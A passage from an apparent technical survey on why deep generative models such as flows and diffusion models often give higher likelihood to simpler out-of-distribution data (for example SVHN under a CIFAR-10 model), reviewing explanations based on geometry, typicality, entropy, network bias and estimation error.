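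Noise helped some other models. For an autoregressive model, which predicts each pixel from the previous ones, it lowered the FID on MNIST from 98.7 to 34.7, compared with 72.0 for the corresponding two-step model. The paper warns that FID is unreliable for some of these comparisons, because the two-step samples looked better despite their worse scores. In the follow-up *Denoising Deep Generative Models*, Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2022) found that noise lowered a flow's FID from 137.2 to 103.2 on MNIST and from 110.5 to 72.3 on Fashion-MNIST, but did not improve it on CIFAR-10. They also tried to remove the noise from the generated samples, which helped only sometimes.

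Their main explanation is that the noisy data still form a very sharp peak around the support, which is hard for a network to fit. With 3,000 noisy directions, getting the width of the noise wrong by 2% lowers the average log-likelihood by about 1.2, twice as much as the wrong weights do in the two-point example. Small errors in the shape of the peak can therefore lower the likelihood more than large errors in how probability is spread along the support. More noise would flatten the peak but also blur the data. But FID measures sample quality, so these results are only indirect evidence about how well the models rank inputs.

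### Why diffusion models partly escape

Diffusion models are usually trained to learn the score at many noise levels rather than to maximise the likelihood directly. The score here is the gradient of the noisy data's log-density.

The two-point example shows why several noise levels help. At noise width σ, the score at x is (m − x)/σ², where m is the average original value of the data points that noise moves to x. Halfway between the points, at x = 0, m is 0.4 with the correct weights and −0.6 with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. With σ = 1, many noisy training points land near 0, so the network can easily learn the correct weights. With σ = 0.1, practically none do, and close to the point 1 the score is (1 − x)/0.01 whatever the weights are, so the network learns almost nothing about the weights.

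*When Scores Learn Geometry* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) derives the general pattern from the logarithm of the blurred density. Near the support, this logarithm contains the terms −v²/2σ² and log r, where v is the distance to the support and r is the data's density within it. The gradient of the first term points straight at the support and has size v/σ², which grows as σ shrinks, while the gradient of log r does not grow. At σ = 0.01 and v = 0.01, the first gradient has size 100, while the gradient of log r has size 1 if the density changes by a factor of 2.7 per unit of length.

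As a result, generated samples end up on the support as long as the network's error grows more slowly than 1/σ² as σ shrinks. To recover r, the error must go to zero. Li, Shen and colleagues prove that if the error meets only the first condition, the samples can follow an arbitrary distribution on the support. At low noise, diffusion models can therefore fail in the same way as models trained by likelihood.

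Ventura, Achilli and colleagues (2024), in *Manifolds, Random Matrices and Spectral Gaps*, explain why this failure need not spoil the samples. Generation goes through three phases:

1. At high noise, the samples move without any preference for the directions of the support.
2. At intermediate noise, they spread out along the support as the data do. The score is most sensitive to the difference between two directions when the noise width is roughly the geometric mean of their standard deviations. For standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, that is about 0.1.
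3. At low noise, the score projects the samples onto the support and hardly depends on r any more.

By the third phase, the samples have already spread out correctly, so a score that ignores r has little effect on their quality. The theory covers Gaussian data on flat supports, and Ventura and colleagues observed similar phases in networks trained on images.

The network's own smoothing also affects what it learns. Farghly, Potaptchik and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis*, compare smoothing a density, as a kernel estimate does, with smoothing its logarithm, which is roughly what a network does when it learns a smoothed score. Smoothing the density spreads probability off the support. On a flat support, smoothing the log-density has an effect only along the support, because the log-density splits into a part that varies along the support and the term −v²/2σ²,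 and averaging that term over nearby points only adds a constant. They prove that this holds approximately for curved supports.

Shen, Hsieh and He (2026), in *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models*, assume accurate scores at moderate and high noise but only coarse ones at low noise. They show that the model then learns a distribution close to one that covers every region of the support holding a noticeable share of the data. That covering distribution can still give a small region a probability that differs from the true one by a constant factor. This is much better than an arbitrary distribution, but the error is enough to change the ranking of two inputs. *Provably Learning Diffusion Models under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) learns the support and the distribution on it separately, using denoising at low noise to learn a representation of the support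 and then training a diffusion model in that representation.

A diffusion model that generates good samples may still not give a usable density score. To compute a likelihood, the model has to run as a continuous flow from the clean input to pure noise. For degenerate data, the true score function grows without limit off the support as the noise goes to zero, and according to the 2024 survey, the flow may then not be well defined. Starting the flow at a small positive noise level avoids the infinity but makes the likelihood depend again on the width of the blur.

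## Do trained generative models give high likelihood to simpler data they have never seen?

Image models often give higher likelihoods to simpler images they have never seen. A model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gives higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to photographs like those it was trained on, and higher ones still to a plain grey square, although it generates neither. The effect depends on the model and the pair of datasets, and it does not occur when the training and test datasets are swapped. It hardly appears in tests on tabular data.

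### The discovery in 2018

Two groups independently reported likelihood inversion in October 2018. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained the flow model Glow separately on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, then scored images from other datasets in the same formats. They reported bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood of an image divided by its number of coordinates, so a lower value means a higher likelihood.

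| Images scored | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| New images from the same dataset | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| SVHN (left) or MNIST (right) | 2.389 | 1.833 |
| One plain image, grey (left) or black (right) | 0.589 | 0.339 |
| Random pixels | 15.773 | 8.686 |

SVHN house numbers get a log-likelihood about 1.1 bits per coordinate higher than new CIFAR-10 images. Over 3,072 coordinates this adds up to about 3,300 bits, so the density of a typical house number is about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image. The whole distribution of SVHN scores is shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few outliers cannot explain the difference.

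Random pixels are also unlike the training data, but they score far worse than any photograph, so a density detector would easily catch them. It would miss the plain grey image, which has the highest likelihood in its column. Nalisnick and colleagues also raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images by moving their pixel values towards mid-grey.

They also trained a Glow on SVHN, and it gave new house numbers 2.057 bits per dimension. The CIFAR-10 model, which was not trained on house numbers, gave them 2.389. Training on house numbers therefore improved their score by only 0.33 bits per dimension, a third of the gap between house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs under the CIFAR-10 model.

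The inversion also occurred on larger datasets. A Glow trained on CelebA, which contains photographs of celebrities' faces, gave higher likelihoods to SVHN than to the faces. A Glow trained on ImageNet gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, and slightly higher ones to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, than to ImageNet. SVHN had higher likelihoods throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows barely changed the gap.

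A variational autoencoder and PixelCNN, an autoregressive model, also showed this inversion. Both gave each possible pixel value a probability, so likelihoods that grow without limit cannot be the whole explanation.

*WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) measured the effect as an AUROC. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 scored only 0.075 against SVHN, but 0.756 against CelebA, 0.938 against shrunken ImageNet images and 1.000 against random noise. It scored 0.506 against upside-down CIFAR-10 photographs, so its likelihoods did not separate them from upright ones. The inversion was much milder for a variational autoencoder trained on Fashion-MNIST, which scored 0.423 against MNIST.

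Choi and colleagues also trained five models and subtracted the variance of their log-likelihoods from the mean. This penalises images on which the models disagree, and raised the AUROC against SVHN from 0.075 to 1.000. They called the result puzzling because their own analysis of a simple Gaussian suggested the correction should not work.

### Swapping the two datasets

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* repeated the measurements in 2024 with newer flows and with diffusion models, on 16 pairs of datasets, each in both directions. The table gives the AUROC of the likelihood alone for six of these pairs. Omniglot is a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets.

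| Training data and OOD data | Flow | Flow, roles swapped | Diffusion | Diffusion, roles swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.063 | 0.987 | 0.064 | 0.996 |
| CelebA and SVHN | 0.146 | 0.996 | 0.087 | 0.996 |
| Fashion-MNIST and MNIST | 0.073 | 1.000 | 0.240 | 0.996 |
| Fashion-MNIST and Omniglot | 0.085 | 1.000 | 0.952 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 and CelebA | 0.391 | 0.921 | 0.360 | 0.877 |
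| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 0.521 | 0.490 | 0.528 | 0.470 |

The AUROC was below 0.5 in 13 of the 32 tests for flows and in 11 of 32 for diffusion models, but no pair of datasets gave a value below 0.5 both before and after swapping which one the model was trained on. For example, a flow gives SVHN higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 whichever of the two it was trained on, so the AUROC is below 0.5 only when it was trained on CIFAR-10.

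The excellent results with the roles swapped are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. If a score ignored the training data and ranked smooth images above detailed ones, swapping the roles would only reverse each comparison. An AUROC of 0.06 in one direction would become 0.94 in the other, and the two values would always add up to 1. For a perfect detector, they would add up to 2. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, they add up to 1.05 with the flow and 1.06 with the diffusion model, so what the models learned from their training data contributed very little to the ranking. For Fashion-MNIST and Omniglot, the sum is 1.09 with the flow but 1.95 with the diffusion model.

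Whether inversion occurs also depends on more than the data. On that last pair, the flow ranked almost all the Omniglot characters above clothing, while the diffusion model ranked nearly all of them below it.

A diffusion model's likelihood comes from a numerical approximation, so approximation error might have caused the inversion. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* tested this by using more steps and more random samples in the calculation. The datasets stayed in the same order, and the result for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST got slightly worse.

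### High-scoring images that the models do not generate

Models trained on CIFAR-10 generate images that look like CIFAR-10, not house numbers, even though they can give house numbers high likelihood. This is possible because a region of high density can have very little probability.

A flow can also give its own samples lower likelihoods than images from a dataset it was not trained on. For the flow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC against SVHN falls from 0.063 to 0.014 when the flow's samples replace the real CIFAR-10 images. A flow trained on MNIST ranks real digits above clothing with an AUROC of 1.000, but it ranks the digits it generates below clothing, with an AUROC of 0.007. This flow has not learned the distribution of digits correctly, despite its perfect detection result on real digits, because real and generated digits would then have the same distribution of likelihoods. The evidence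 for diffusion models is less clear, because the paper gives two very different values for the same test on MNIST (0.000 and 0.843). Its two values for CIFAR-10 against SVHN are both 0.000.

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, looked for the images to which a diffusion model gives the highest density. While removing noise, an ordinary sampler adds a little fresh noise at each step. Their method has two stages:

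1. Run an ordinary sampler until the image reaches a chosen noise level.
2. Remove the remaining noise without adding any fresh noise.

If the data were Gaussian, the second stage would lead almost exactly to the most probable clean image for the given noisy one. This is not guaranteed for real images, so Karczewski and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10 by also running an ordinary sampler 512 times from the same noisy image, at each of several noise levels. None of these samples had a higher likelihood than the image from their method.

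They then applied the method to models trained on faces, churches and ImageNet photographs. Starting the second stage at a high noise level gave blank images, and starting it at a low level gave blurred pictures. Moderate levels gave cartoon-like drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons.

The point of highest density in a distribution need not look like a typical sample. In a high-dimensional Gaussian, for example, the density peaks at the centre, but almost all samples lie far from it. A model whose density peaks at strange images is therefore not necessarily wrong, but a detector that flags only low likelihoods will accept all of those images.

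Blurring real photographs has a similar effect. Karczewski and colleagues blurred 192 face photographs that the model had not trained on, each at six strengths. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blurring raised it more. A density detector trained on sharp faces would therefore tend to rate out-of-focus pictures as more normal than sharp ones.

Across all 1,344 images, blurred and unblurred, the log-likelihood had a 97% correlation with how small the image file was after PNG compression. Blurring probably accounts for much of this correlation, since it both shrinks files and raises likelihoods. The correlation among the unblurred images alone could be considerably lower.

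### What pairs of small images can show

Models trained on CIFAR-10 give high likelihoods to SVHN images, which is enough to refute the assumption that OOD inputs always get low likelihoods. Several groups have reproduced this result with different models. The experiments with faces show that likelihoods can also be misleading for larger images, of 256 × 256 pixels.

The benchmark pairs are much weaker evidence of how often a deployed detector would fail. Researchers chose them because their formats match, not because they represent the inputs a detector is likely to receive. The 32 tests in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* also reuse nine datasets. In the colour-image tests, AUROC fell below 0.25 only when SVHN was the OOD data. Without SVHN, the lowest values were 0.370 for flows and 0.340 for diffusion models. These results are still bad, but far from the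 near-total inversion that made the problem famous.

Studies of nominally the same pair can also get different results. For CIFAR-10 against CelebA, Choi and colleagues measured 0.756 with Glow, while the 2024 study measured 0.391 with a different flow. The 2024 study used a simplified, cropped version of CelebA, so either the model or the images could explain the difference.

Comparing two datasets also cannot isolate a cause, because images of house numbers differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in subject, contrast, smoothness and intrinsic dimension. To find out which difference matters, an experiment has to change one and keep the others fixed, as the blurring experiment partly does.

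### Tables of data

A low AUROC can simply mean that a dataset is hard for every method. Kim and colleagues therefore define inversion by comparison with other detectors. Their definition has two conditions:

- More than a share β of the other detectors have a higher AUROC than the likelihood.
- The smallest lead among those better detectors is greater than γ.

CIFAR-10 against SVHN meets both conditions easily, since other detectors exceed 0.9 there while Glow's likelihood is close to 0.

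The second condition is very strict. Suppose the likelihood had an AUROC of 0.10, twelve detectors had 0.90 and one had 0.11. The smallest lead would be 0.01, so this would not count as inversion for any γ of 0.01 or more. The published findings do not depend on this weakness, because Kim and colleagues also tried the average and the largest lead.

They tested a simple flow called NICE and 13 other detectors on all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a collection of anomaly-detection benchmarks. Each detector trained on half of the normal rows. With β between 8/13 and 12/13 and γ between 0.3 and 0.6, no dataset showed inversion. No detector led the flow by more than 0.166 on any dataset. The flow had the best average AUROC, at 0.8575, and the next best method had 0.8363. The flow ranked first or second on 40% of the datasets and ninth or lower on 6%.

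Failure usually means an AUROC below 0.5, and by that standard the flow failed on one dataset, yeast, where it scored 0.465. Eight of the other 13 detectors also scored below 0.5 there, and the best reached only 0.632. Likelihood also worked well in an earlier study by Choi and colleagues, who trained a variational autoencoder on normal credit-card transactions. Its likelihood separated them from fraudulent ones with an AUROC of 0.946.

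The averages on ADBench are somewhat optimistic because Kim and colleagues chose one group of settings per method to maximise its mean AUROC over the same 47 datasets, which requires knowing which points are anomalies. They did this for every method, so the comparison between methods is fairer than the absolute figures.

A larger limitation is that the anomalies in these tests differ in kind from those in the image experiments. The image experiments use a different, simpler dataset as the anomalies, whereas frauds and similar anomalies usually deviate from normal values. A closer tabular counterpart of the grey square would be a row of readings from a machine whose sensors are all stuck at their averages. A fitted Gaussian would give that row the highest possible density. Good results on ADBench therefore support using likelihoods for the anomalies it contains, but do not show that inversion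 cannot occur in tabular data.

### Dimension and correlation

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between tables and images partly to dimension. Most of their tables have fewer than 100 columns, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates. A slightly higher likelihood for OOD data in each coordinate can add up to a much higher likelihood overall. For example, if normal rows have independent standard normal columns, and OOD rows differ only in having a standard deviation of 0.9, a perfect density model has an AUROC of 0.47 with one column, 0.37 with ten, 0.15 with 100 and practically 0 with 3,072. If the two standard deviations are swapped, adding columns improves detection, and the AUROC rises from 0.53 with one column to 0.85 with 100.

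They prove a more general result, in which a lower bound on the likelihood gap between normal and OOD data falls in proportion to the dimension. This bound allows the inversion to worsen as the dimension grows, but doesn't prove that it will. They need stronger assumptions about every coordinate to prove that the AUROC must fall.

They also tested the idea on images by converting them into nearly independent components and keeping only some of these. For a flow trained on CIFAR-100 and tested against SVHN, the AUROC rose from 0.084 with 1,024 components to 0.349 with 30. With the roles swapped, it fell from 0.993 to 0.862. Both changes match the prediction. But even with 30 components, flows trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CelebA still ranked SVHN as more normal than in-distribution images, and many tables have at least that many columns.

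Their account also relies on correlation between features. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, while the columns of a table can measure unrelated things. Kim and colleagues use the ratio of intrinsic to ambient dimension as an indirect measure of correlation, and this ratio is far lower for images than for most tables. They report that the ratio was below 0.5 for 82% of the 28 tables on which the flow did not rank first or second. That figure means little without the corresponding share for the other 19 tables.

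Their tests on embeddings complicate this explanation. An embedding is a list of features that a pretrained network computes from an image or text. On the five image datasets in ADBench, the flow's AUROC on embeddings was 0.953 for CIFAR-10, 0.946 for Fashion-MNIST, 0.910 for MVTec AD (photographs of industrial defects), 0.895 for MNIST-C (corrupted digits) and 0.584 for SVHN. The flow beat the six other deep-learning detectors on all five datasets, so even the low SVHN result was not an inversion by their definition.

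The CIFAR-10 embeddings had an estimated intrinsic dimension of 23, and the SVHN embeddings had one of 18, out of 512 coordinates. These ratios of about 4% are higher than the 0.4% or less for raw pixels, but much lower than the ratio for a typical tabular dataset. Data can therefore lie close to a very low-dimensional set without causing likelihood inversion. The comparison with raw images is imperfect, though, because none of these tests compares one image dataset with another, as the test of CIFAR-10 against SVHN does.

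### Speech

*Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* examines likelihoods in F5-TTS, a continuous flow trained on about 100,000 hours of recordings to turn text into speech. The task is to find mispronounced speech sounds in 5,180 recordings of children aged 6 to 11. A speech-recognition model first divides each recording into individual sounds. The flow then runs backwards from the recording to noise, and the detector computes the likelihood of one sound given the rest of the recording as context.

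The paper illustrates inversion with one example, the vowel in "cat", for which a mispronunciation got a higher likelihood than a correct pronunciation. Noise in place of the vowel was easy to recognise. The likelihood was not inverted over the whole dataset, where its AUROC was 0.641, which is weak but better than chance. Comparing each likelihood with one computed under different conditions raised the AUROC to 0.668.

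The proposed remedy uses the path between noise and speech instead of the likelihood. Training encourages the flow to follow straight paths, so a bent path may indicate an unusual sound. If x(0) is the noise and x(1) the recorded sound, the score is

COS = average over t from 0 to 1 of the cosine of the angle between x(t) − x(0) and x(1) − x(0)

A perfectly straight path scores 1. In the "cat" example, this score ranked the correct pronunciation above the wrong one. Over the whole dataset, its AUROC was 0.738 when compared with the same score under different conditions, but only 0.516 on its own, which is worse than the plain likelihood. The path therefore contains some information that the likelihood misses, but its score performed far worse than a detector based on speech recognition, which reached 0.915.

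### Text

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the probability of a text is the product of these. Repetition makes a text easy to predict. Suppose the negative log-probability of a ten-word sentence is 5 bits per word the first time and 0.1 bits per word in every later copy. Fifty copies then average about 0.2 bits per word, compared with 5 for ordinary prose. A detector that flags only improbable texts would accept the repetition as extremely normal, much as a detector based on an image model accepts a plain grey square. Texts are discrete, so this problem can occur without any density or degenerate distribution.

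Results on ordinary texts show weak detection more than inversion. In tests by Kim and colleagues, a flow on text embeddings had an AUROC of 0.759 for AG News articles, 0.655 for newsgroup posts, 0.619 for Amazon reviews and 0.501 for IMDb film reviews. The best of the other deep-learning detectors reached only 0.540 on IMDb. These figures describe the density of embeddings, not the probability that a language model gives to the words themselves.

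Hofmann and colleagues' translation experiment used perplexity, which is based on the probability of words. Perplexity missed 77.1% of OOD texts. At the same threshold, random guessing would miss 95%, and a strongly inverted score would miss nearly all.

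## Is likelihood inversion caused by geometry, entropy or the network?

Geometry, entropy and the network probably all contribute to likelihood inversion, but they explain different things. Image networks give high likelihood to pictures whose pixels are easy to predict from their neighbours, whatever the pictures show. Geometry explains how a model can give house numbers a high density without generating any. The entropy explanation relies on an identity that holds whatever the cause. Researchers still disagree on whether the model or the score is wrong. In 2026, *The Signal in the Noise* listed typical sets, estimation error and low-level features as competing explanations.

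### Typical sets

In high dimensions, samples rarely fall in the region of highest density. In the earlier example of a Gaussian with 3,072 coordinates, the density at distance r from the centre is proportional to exp(−r²/2), while the volume of a thin shell grows as r³⁰⁷¹. Their product peaks at r ≈ 55.4, so samples fall near that distance, although the density at the centre is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times the density there. If the centre is a plain grey image, the Gaussian practically never generates it.

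Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that house numbers are in a similar position under a model of CIFAR-10. They define typicality through the entropy H, which is the average of −log p(x) over samples from p. An input is typical if

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

For the Gaussian above, this becomes ½·|3,072 − r²| ≤ ε, which describes the shell. The test estimates H from the training images and flags images whose likelihoods are too high or too low. It would flag SVHN under the 2018 Glow, which assigned much higher likelihoods to house numbers than to its training images.

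The typicality test is worse than plain likelihood at detecting some out-of-distribution data. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, compared the two on ResFlow, another flow for images. With CIFAR-10 as training data, typicality raised the AUROC against SVHN from 0.026 to 0.887 but lowered it against CelebA from 0.635 to 0.363. CelebA's face images had likelihoods closer to the CIFAR-10 average than most CIFAR-10 images did.

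Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, construct a case in which likelihood and typicality tests both do no better than chance. They draw points from a standard normal distribution in a plane and move each one onto a diagonal line, keeping its distance from the centre. The moved points form a degenerate distribution, but their log-densities under the original distribution are distributed exactly as before, so both tests have an AUROC of 0.5.

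They also argue that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. Suppose each of 100 coordinates is independently 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise. Typical sequences have about 75 ones, so the sequence of 100 ones is not typical, but it is 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 ones. Replacing one of those sequences in the typical set with the all-ones sequence gives a set of the same size with a higher total probability. The typical set is therefore not the only small set with high total probability. Its distinguishing property is that its members are almost equally probable, which OOD detection does not require.

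### Entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, start from an identity. Let p be the in-distribution density, q the OOD density and m the model's density. Writing log m as log p − log(p/m) and averaging over p gives

average of log m over p = −H(p) − KL(p‖m)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The same holds for q. Subtracting the two gives the gap in average log-likelihood between in-distribution and OOD inputs:

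gap = KL(q‖m) − KL(p‖m) + H(q) − H(p)

The likelihood is inverted on average when this gap is negative. If the model is perfect, KL(p‖m) is zero, and the likelihood is inverted when the in-distribution entropy exceeds the OOD entropy by more than KL(q‖m).

In Zhang and Wischik's example, the in-distribution data follow a standard normal distribution and the OOD data follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1. With a perfect model, KL(q‖m) is 1.81 and the entropy difference H(q) − H(p) is −2.30. The gap is their sum, −0.49, so the OOD data score higher on average even though they fit the model worse.

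A negative average gap does not by itself mean that most pairs are in the wrong order, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to bound the AUROC. An inverted likelihood has an AUROC of at most σ²/μ², where μ is the size of the average gap and σ is the standard deviation of the difference in log-likelihood between a random OOD input and a random in-distribution input. For a gap of three standard deviations, the limit is 0.11.

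In the 2018 measurements, SVHN images took 0.33 more bits per coordinate to encode under the Glow trained on CIFAR-10 than under one trained on SVHN. The CIFAR-10 model's divergence from the SVHN distribution is therefore at least 0.33 bits per coordinate, or about 1,000 bits per image. SVHN images still get higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images under this model because their lower entropy outweighs the divergence.

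Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem raise a serious objection to their own argument. If the model were perfect and house numbers could not occur in the CIFAR-10 distribution, KL(q‖m) would be infinite and house numbers would have a likelihood of zero. Their likelihood is not zero in practice, so the model's fit may be part of the problem. The identity also requires densities or discrete probabilities, so it does not apply directly to models whose probability lies on a lower-dimensional set.

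Another difficulty is that a dataset's entropy does not measure the complexity of its images. A dataset of copies of one plain grey image has zero entropy, and so does a dataset of copies of one image of random pixels. Yet the CIFAR-10 Glow gave the grey image a far higher likelihood than random pixels. Because the entropies are equal, the whole difference comes from the divergence, which depends on what the network has learned.

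### Adding noise to house numbers

Kim and Yoon tested the entropy account by adding Gaussian noise to SVHN images but not to the in-distribution images. With Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 or CelebA, the AUROC rose steadily with the noise and approached 1 once the standard deviation of the noise exceeded about 0.01, which is between two and three grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

Their first theorem explains why. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ grey levels has an entropy of log₂(4.13σ) bits per coordinate. Any dataset with this noise added has at least that much entropy, and no model can encode data in fewer bits on average than their entropy. The 2018 Glow needed 3.464 bits per coordinate for new CIFAR-10 images. The noise alone has that entropy at σ = 2.67 grey levels, or 0.0104 of the pixel range. With more noise than this, no model that matches Glow on CIFAR-10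 can give noisy house numbers a higher average likelihood than CIFAR-10 images.

The impressive agreement with the experiment doesn't show what causes inversion. The bound applies to every model, including one whose high density on house numbers is purely an error. The noise also makes pixels harder to predict from their neighbours and spreads the images in all directions, so explanations based on network bias or dimension predict the same result.

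Kim and Yoon's method, SPEM, adds more noise to images that look less like the training data, because a detector can't identify the OOD images in advance and add noise only to them. SPEM extracts an image's features with a classifier trained on ImageNet and computes the cosine similarity λ between them and the features of the most similar training image. It then adds noise with standard deviation α(1 − λ), where α is a constant, and scores the noisy image with the flow.

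In a variant called SPEM-noise, the flow receives only the noise, not the image. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, SPEM had an AUROC of 0.992 and SPEM-noise 0.994. Kim and Yoon infer that entropy, rather than image content, dominates flow likelihoods. But λ alone reached 0.995 and did at least as well as SPEM-noise on all ten pairs of datasets. Less similar images get stronger noise, which has a lower likelihood, so the flow mostly converts the similarity to a different scale.

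To check whether the flow adds anything, Kim and Yoon replaced λ with random numbers that separated the two groups only moderately. The flow did contribute when it was trained on SVHN and tested against CIFAR-10, where SPEM reached an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.759 for λ alone. However, the likelihood of unaltered images had an AUROC of 0.997 on this pair, so the noise made detection worse.

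### Flows that predict pixels from their neighbours

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked inside flows such as Glow and its predecessor RealNVP. These consist of coupling layers, each of which splits the pixels into two groups, a and b. The layer leaves a unchanged and replaces b with

(b + t(a)) · exp(s(a))

where a neural network computes the shift t and the scale s. The sum of the entries of s(a) is added to the log-likelihood, so training favours large scales. But large scales also magnify b + t(a), and the Gaussian noise density penalises large outputs. The layer can therefore afford a large scale only if −t(a) predicts b accurately. Halving the prediction error allows the scale to double, which adds one bit per predicted pixel. The gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 under Glow is 1.1 bits per coordinate, about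 what errors half as large would produce.

In the standard design, a and b alternate in a checkerboard pattern, so the network can predict each pixel from the ones beside it. Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the predictions of a flow trained on Fashion-MNIST and found them accurate for MNIST digits too, although the flow was not trained on any. The scale was largest in plain areas, where a black pixel surrounded by black pixels is easy to predict.

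Flows can also predict pixels by passing information between layers. When Kirichenko and colleagues made the layers alternate between updating the top and bottom halves of the image, the second layer reproduced the top half of a digit almost perfectly from the bottom half. The bottom half of an unfamiliar digit doesn't determine the top half, but the first layer had encoded the top half there, and the second layer decoded it.

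They then tried to block both shortcuts by forcing the prediction network to pass information through a narrow layer. When that layer had 50 or 10 units, the flow gave clothing much higher likelihood than digits. The narrow layer helped only partly on CelebA faces, which still had slightly lower likelihood than house numbers.

*Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks* (Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues, 2020) compared Glow models trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and a general collection of 80 million small images. The models ranked images almost identically, with correlations above 0.96 for every pair. Rankings from small Glows limited to patches of 8 × 8 pixels correlated above 0.95 with those from the full models.

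In another test, Schirrmeister and colleagues separated texture from content using the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude and a phase. They combined the amplitudes of one image with the phases of a second. To a person, the result looks like the second image, but its likelihood correlated above 0.8 with the first image's likelihood and below 0.05 with the second's.

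They also replaced the convolutional parts of Glow, which process small neighbourhoods of pixels, with fully connected ones. This raised the AUROC for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST from 0.15 to 0.81, although the model needed 4.8 bits per coordinate instead of 2.9. The architecture clearly matters, but the change that improved detection also made the density model much worse. Giving smooth images higher likelihood may therefore be partly correct. If smooth photographs are more predictable, an accurate density model has to give them higher likelihood.

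Coupling layers cannot be the whole cause, because autoregressive and diffusion models don't have them and also invert CIFAR-10 and SVHN, as does ResFlow, which uses a different kind of invertible layer. Karczewski and colleagues also used a diffusion model when they found that blurring always raised the likelihood of faces. Convolutions may give these models a similar bias, but Kirichenko and colleagues' mechanism does not establish that. For Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, ResFlow's likelihood was not inverted and had an AUROC of 0.880. Inversion therefore depends more heavily on the model for this pair than for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, where it occurs in many kinds of model.

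### Errors where the model never trained

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath attribute inversion to estimation error. They argue that the CIFAR-10 distribution gives images of house numbers no density, and that the model wrongly assigns them high density. They use a small discrete example to show that a very good model can have this error.

Suppose the training distribution consists of 1,000,000 equally likely images, and the OOD distribution consists of 10,000 others. A model takes 1% of the probability from the training images and spreads it evenly over the OOD images. Each training image now has probability 0.99 in a million and each OOD image has one in a million, so every OOD image scores higher. The average log-likelihood of in-distribution images falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8256. If there are just 100 OOD images, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough to make them all score higher.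 The average then falls to −13.8156, and only one generated image in 10,000 is OOD.

Maximum likelihood does little to prevent such errors. It heavily penalises a model for giving training images too little probability, but it penalises probability placed elsewhere only by the small amount this takes from the training images. In a related result, Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density and any finite set of OOD images, there is another density that matches it on all training images and is arbitrarily high on the OOD images. Their construction gives held-out images zero density, so validation would expose it. The discrete example is more worrying because the model also does well on held-out data.

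Both groups also successfully trained models to assign lower likelihood to a given OOD dataset. Zhang and colleagues found that this did not lower the likelihood that PixelCNN++, an autoregressive model, assigned to its training distribution. A model can therefore fit the training distribution equally well without the inversion. The original density could still be correct, however. If house numbers have high density but almost no total probability under the true distribution, removing that probability would also barely lower the likelihood on the training distribution.

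Estimation error alone also doesn't explain why models overestimate the likelihood of smooth images in particular. Zhang and colleagues suggest that there are fewer smooth images than textured ones, so it takes less misplaced probability to give each smooth image a high likelihood. They also point to the combination of network architecture and maximum-likelihood training. The first reason is close to the geometric explanation, and the second is close to network bias.

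### A thin line beside a thin sheet

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* uses dimension instead of the number of images, with the common sheet and rare line described earlier. The sheet represents the training data and has standard deviations σ, σ and ε, and weight 1 − δ. The line represents the OOD data and has standard deviations ε, σ and ε, and a tiny weight δ.

The peak density of a Gaussian in three dimensions is its weight divided by (2π)^(3/2) times the product of its standard deviations. The peaks are therefore

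- sheet: (1 − δ) / ((2π)^(3/2) · σ²ε)
- line: δ / ((2π)^(3/2) · σε²)

Dividing the second by the first gives δσ/((1 − δ)ε). For small δ, this ratio exceeds 1 when ε < σδ. The table uses σ = 1 and δ = 0.001, so the two peaks should be about equal at ε = 0.001.

| Thinness ε | Peak density of the sheet | Peak density of the line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.3 | 0.63 |
| 0.001 | 63 | 63 |
| 0.0001 | 634 | 6,349 |

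In every row, the model generates a point on the line once in 1,000 draws. Making both Gaussians thinner changes which one has the higher density but not how often the model samples from either.

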